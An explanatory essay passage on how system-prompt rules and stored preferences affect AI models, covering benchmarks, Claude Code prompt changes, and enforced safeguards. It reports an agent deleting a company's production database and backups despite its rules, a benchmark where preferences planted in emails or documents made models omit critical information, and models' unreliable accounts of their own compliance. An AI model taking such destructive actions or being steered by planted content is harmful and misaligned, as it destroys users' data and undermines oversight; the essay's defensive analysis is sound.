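A third person had a long, heavily revised prompt but had given up trying to reduce flattery, because every attempt also gave Claude an "edgy" persona. They thought this persona wrote worse code and was less well calibrated on probability questions. A compliance rate would not show this side effect, because the flattery did go away.

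Others were happy with their prompts. One reader ran the same request with and without that third person's instructions and thought the answer with them was much stronger, but this was a single comparison and the reader knew which answer was which. A researcher who writes a separate prompt for each project admitted not knowing whether the prompts help.

The reports are fairly consistent with each other. People mostly agree that a prompt can change a model's manner, but disagree about whether it can make the model think better. The reports also suggest, as a simple precaution, asking for observable behaviour instead of a character. "Don't open with praise" is a narrower instruction than "be brutally honest", so it gives the model less of a role to play.

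### Rules that affect the wrong replies

A rule in a system prompt is present for every reply, including those its author never considered. Many apps automatically create similar standing instructions by saving a user's preferences and adding them to later conversations. Several recent benchmarks test what happens when a saved preference doesn't suit the task.

In *BenchPreS* (2026), models wrote formal messages for users whose stored preferences didn't always suit the task. Some put emojis in financial advice, and one laid out a document about a legal dispute as a school newsletter. Gemini 3 Pro applied preferences 89% of the time when they were appropriate and 86% of the time when they weren't. Adding a prompt to apply them selectively cut the second figure to 13% and the first only to 85%. This suggests that an extra instruction can prevent much of the harm another would cause.

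Some newer models are better at judging when a stored preference applies without help, at least when choosing between prepared answers. In *PairPref* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 used the preference in 76% to 79% of the situations that called for it and 18% to 23% of those that didn't. But when models wrote their own answers, they often used the preference in both kinds of situation. Most of the unsuitable preferences were on the same topic as the request, so an app can't solve the problem just by filtering out unrelated ones.

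*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether stored preferences make models leave out information that a user needs for a decision. With a neutral memory, 4% to 16% of answers missed a critical item. When a preference was planted in a forwarded email, search result or shared document, Gemini and DeepSeek almost always stored it, and the share of incomplete answers rose by 67 to 77 percentage points. Unlike emojis in a financial letter, these omissions were usually not visible to the user. A test of compliance would still count the answers as successes because the models followed the stored preference.

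Professional prompt writers can also miss the harm a rule does. In April 2026, Anthropic added a rule to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had tested the rule for several weeks without finding a problem. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the company withdrew the rule four days after releasing it.

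Developers can write narrower rules, but exceptions make a prompt longer, and nobody can anticipate every request. The rule "Answer in at most three sentences" could exempt safety warnings and deadlines, for example. Claude Code also lets developers attach rules to particular kinds of file, so the rules enter the input only when the agent works with those files.

Sometimes it makes sense to accept a rule's side effects. Claude Code's system prompt used to tell the model to write no code comments by default, which Anthropic knew was wrong for some requests. It kept the rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments, so a blanket rule did less harm than having no rule. For newer models, the company replaced it with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The old rule's side effects were probably much the same for older and newer models, but its benefit had shrunk.

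### Long prompts

Current models accept very long inputs, so a long prompt now rarely crowds out more useful material in the literal sense, though people still raise this objection. The LessWrong commenter who gave up on reducing flattery had about 25,000 words of instructions, most of them notes that Claude had written for later conversations. Replies began after about five seconds. The commenter estimated that each message would cost about 20 cents with Claude Sonnet through Anthropic's API, or about 5 cents with caching. One enthusiast can afford that, but a business answering a million customers can't.

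The more serious worry is that adding rules lowers compliance with the important ones, as it does in tests with many simultaneous rules. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* advises keeping each configuration file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. Yet Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between a file's length and either success or cost. The content of the instructions mattered more. When the researchers removed the testing advice from the generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 16% on one set of tasks and 21% on the other, with no significant change in success.

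Anthropic's experience suggests that a system prompt can accumulate a lot of text that is no longer useful. The company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. In notes on a talk with the Claude Code team, Willison writes that lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the latest models' work, but he gives no figures. Neither source justifies having no system prompt, since Anthropic kept the rest of its own and coding evaluations may not measure everything the deleted rules were for.

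### False confidence

A rule that works most of the time can make people careless. Suppose a shop's chatbot quotes a price in 20% of its replies to customers who ask for one, and an employee who reads every reply catches 95% of these quotes before they go out. These customers then see a price 1% of the time. The shop adds a rule against quoting prices, and the chatbot's rate falls to 2%. After a few quiet weeks the employee stops checking, so these customers now see a price 2% of the time, twice as often as before the rule.

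If the employee had kept checking, the rate would have been 0.1%, so the rule was a good one and the harm came from treating it as a replacement for the check. That is a sensible reply to the objection, but it relies on people staying alert to a failure they hardly ever see, which they are bad at. Where software can do the check, that is better than telling employees to be careful, because software applies the same check every time. Where it can't, recording the measured failure rate next to the rule would at least remind the next person that the rate isn't zero.

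A user whose system prompt forbids apologies risks little by trusting the rule too much, because they see every failure and each one does little harm.

### Preferences and guarantees

It helps to sort the rules in a prompt by how much harm a single violation would do. "Don't apologize", a length limit and a ban on bullet points are preferences. Each violation does a little harm, so preventing most of them provides most of the benefit. Other rules are meant as guarantees, such as a rule that an agent never deletes customers' data. Strong wording doesn't turn a preference into a guarantee, even if the prompt says "NEVER use bullet points".

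On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, along with its backups. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered using a three-month-old backup.

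When the founder, Jer Crane, confronted the agent, it quoted a rule from its instructions: "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent had deleted the database through Railway, so the rule didn't literally cover what it did. A person would understand that deleting a company's data is also off limits. The agent said it had broken its rules, but models' accounts of their own compliance are unreliable. Much of Crane's criticism was about the design of Railway's systems.

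A rule against such deletions is still worth writing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a year, and an agent tries to delete something vital in 1 in 1,000 sessions without the rule and 1 in 10,000 with it. The rule cuts the expected number of disasters from ten a year to one, so it's probably the most valuable sentence in the prompt. A tenfold reduction would satisfy someone who wants fewer apologies, but it still leaves this company with about a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a year.

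The company needs a safeguard that works whatever the model does. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and directs developers to other tools for anything that must not happen. Permission settings can block particular commands, tools or files. A hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool, can inspect the action and stop it. The company could also give the agent a login that can't delete the database, and keep the backups somewhere the agent can't reach.

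These controls work because software can recognize a deletion and refuse it. Some guarantees can't be enforced this way. A hospital might want its chatbot never to give a dangerous answer about a drug, but no program can reliably identify every dangerous answer. A second model can catch some of them, and so can a pharmacist who reads the replies before patients do. If the remaining risk is too high, the hospital shouldn't give the chatbot that job, however good its system prompt is.

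The rule in the prompt remains useful even with a reliable block in place, because an agent told not to delete the database will usually not try. Without that instruction, it may try, meet the block and waste time looking for another way to do it.
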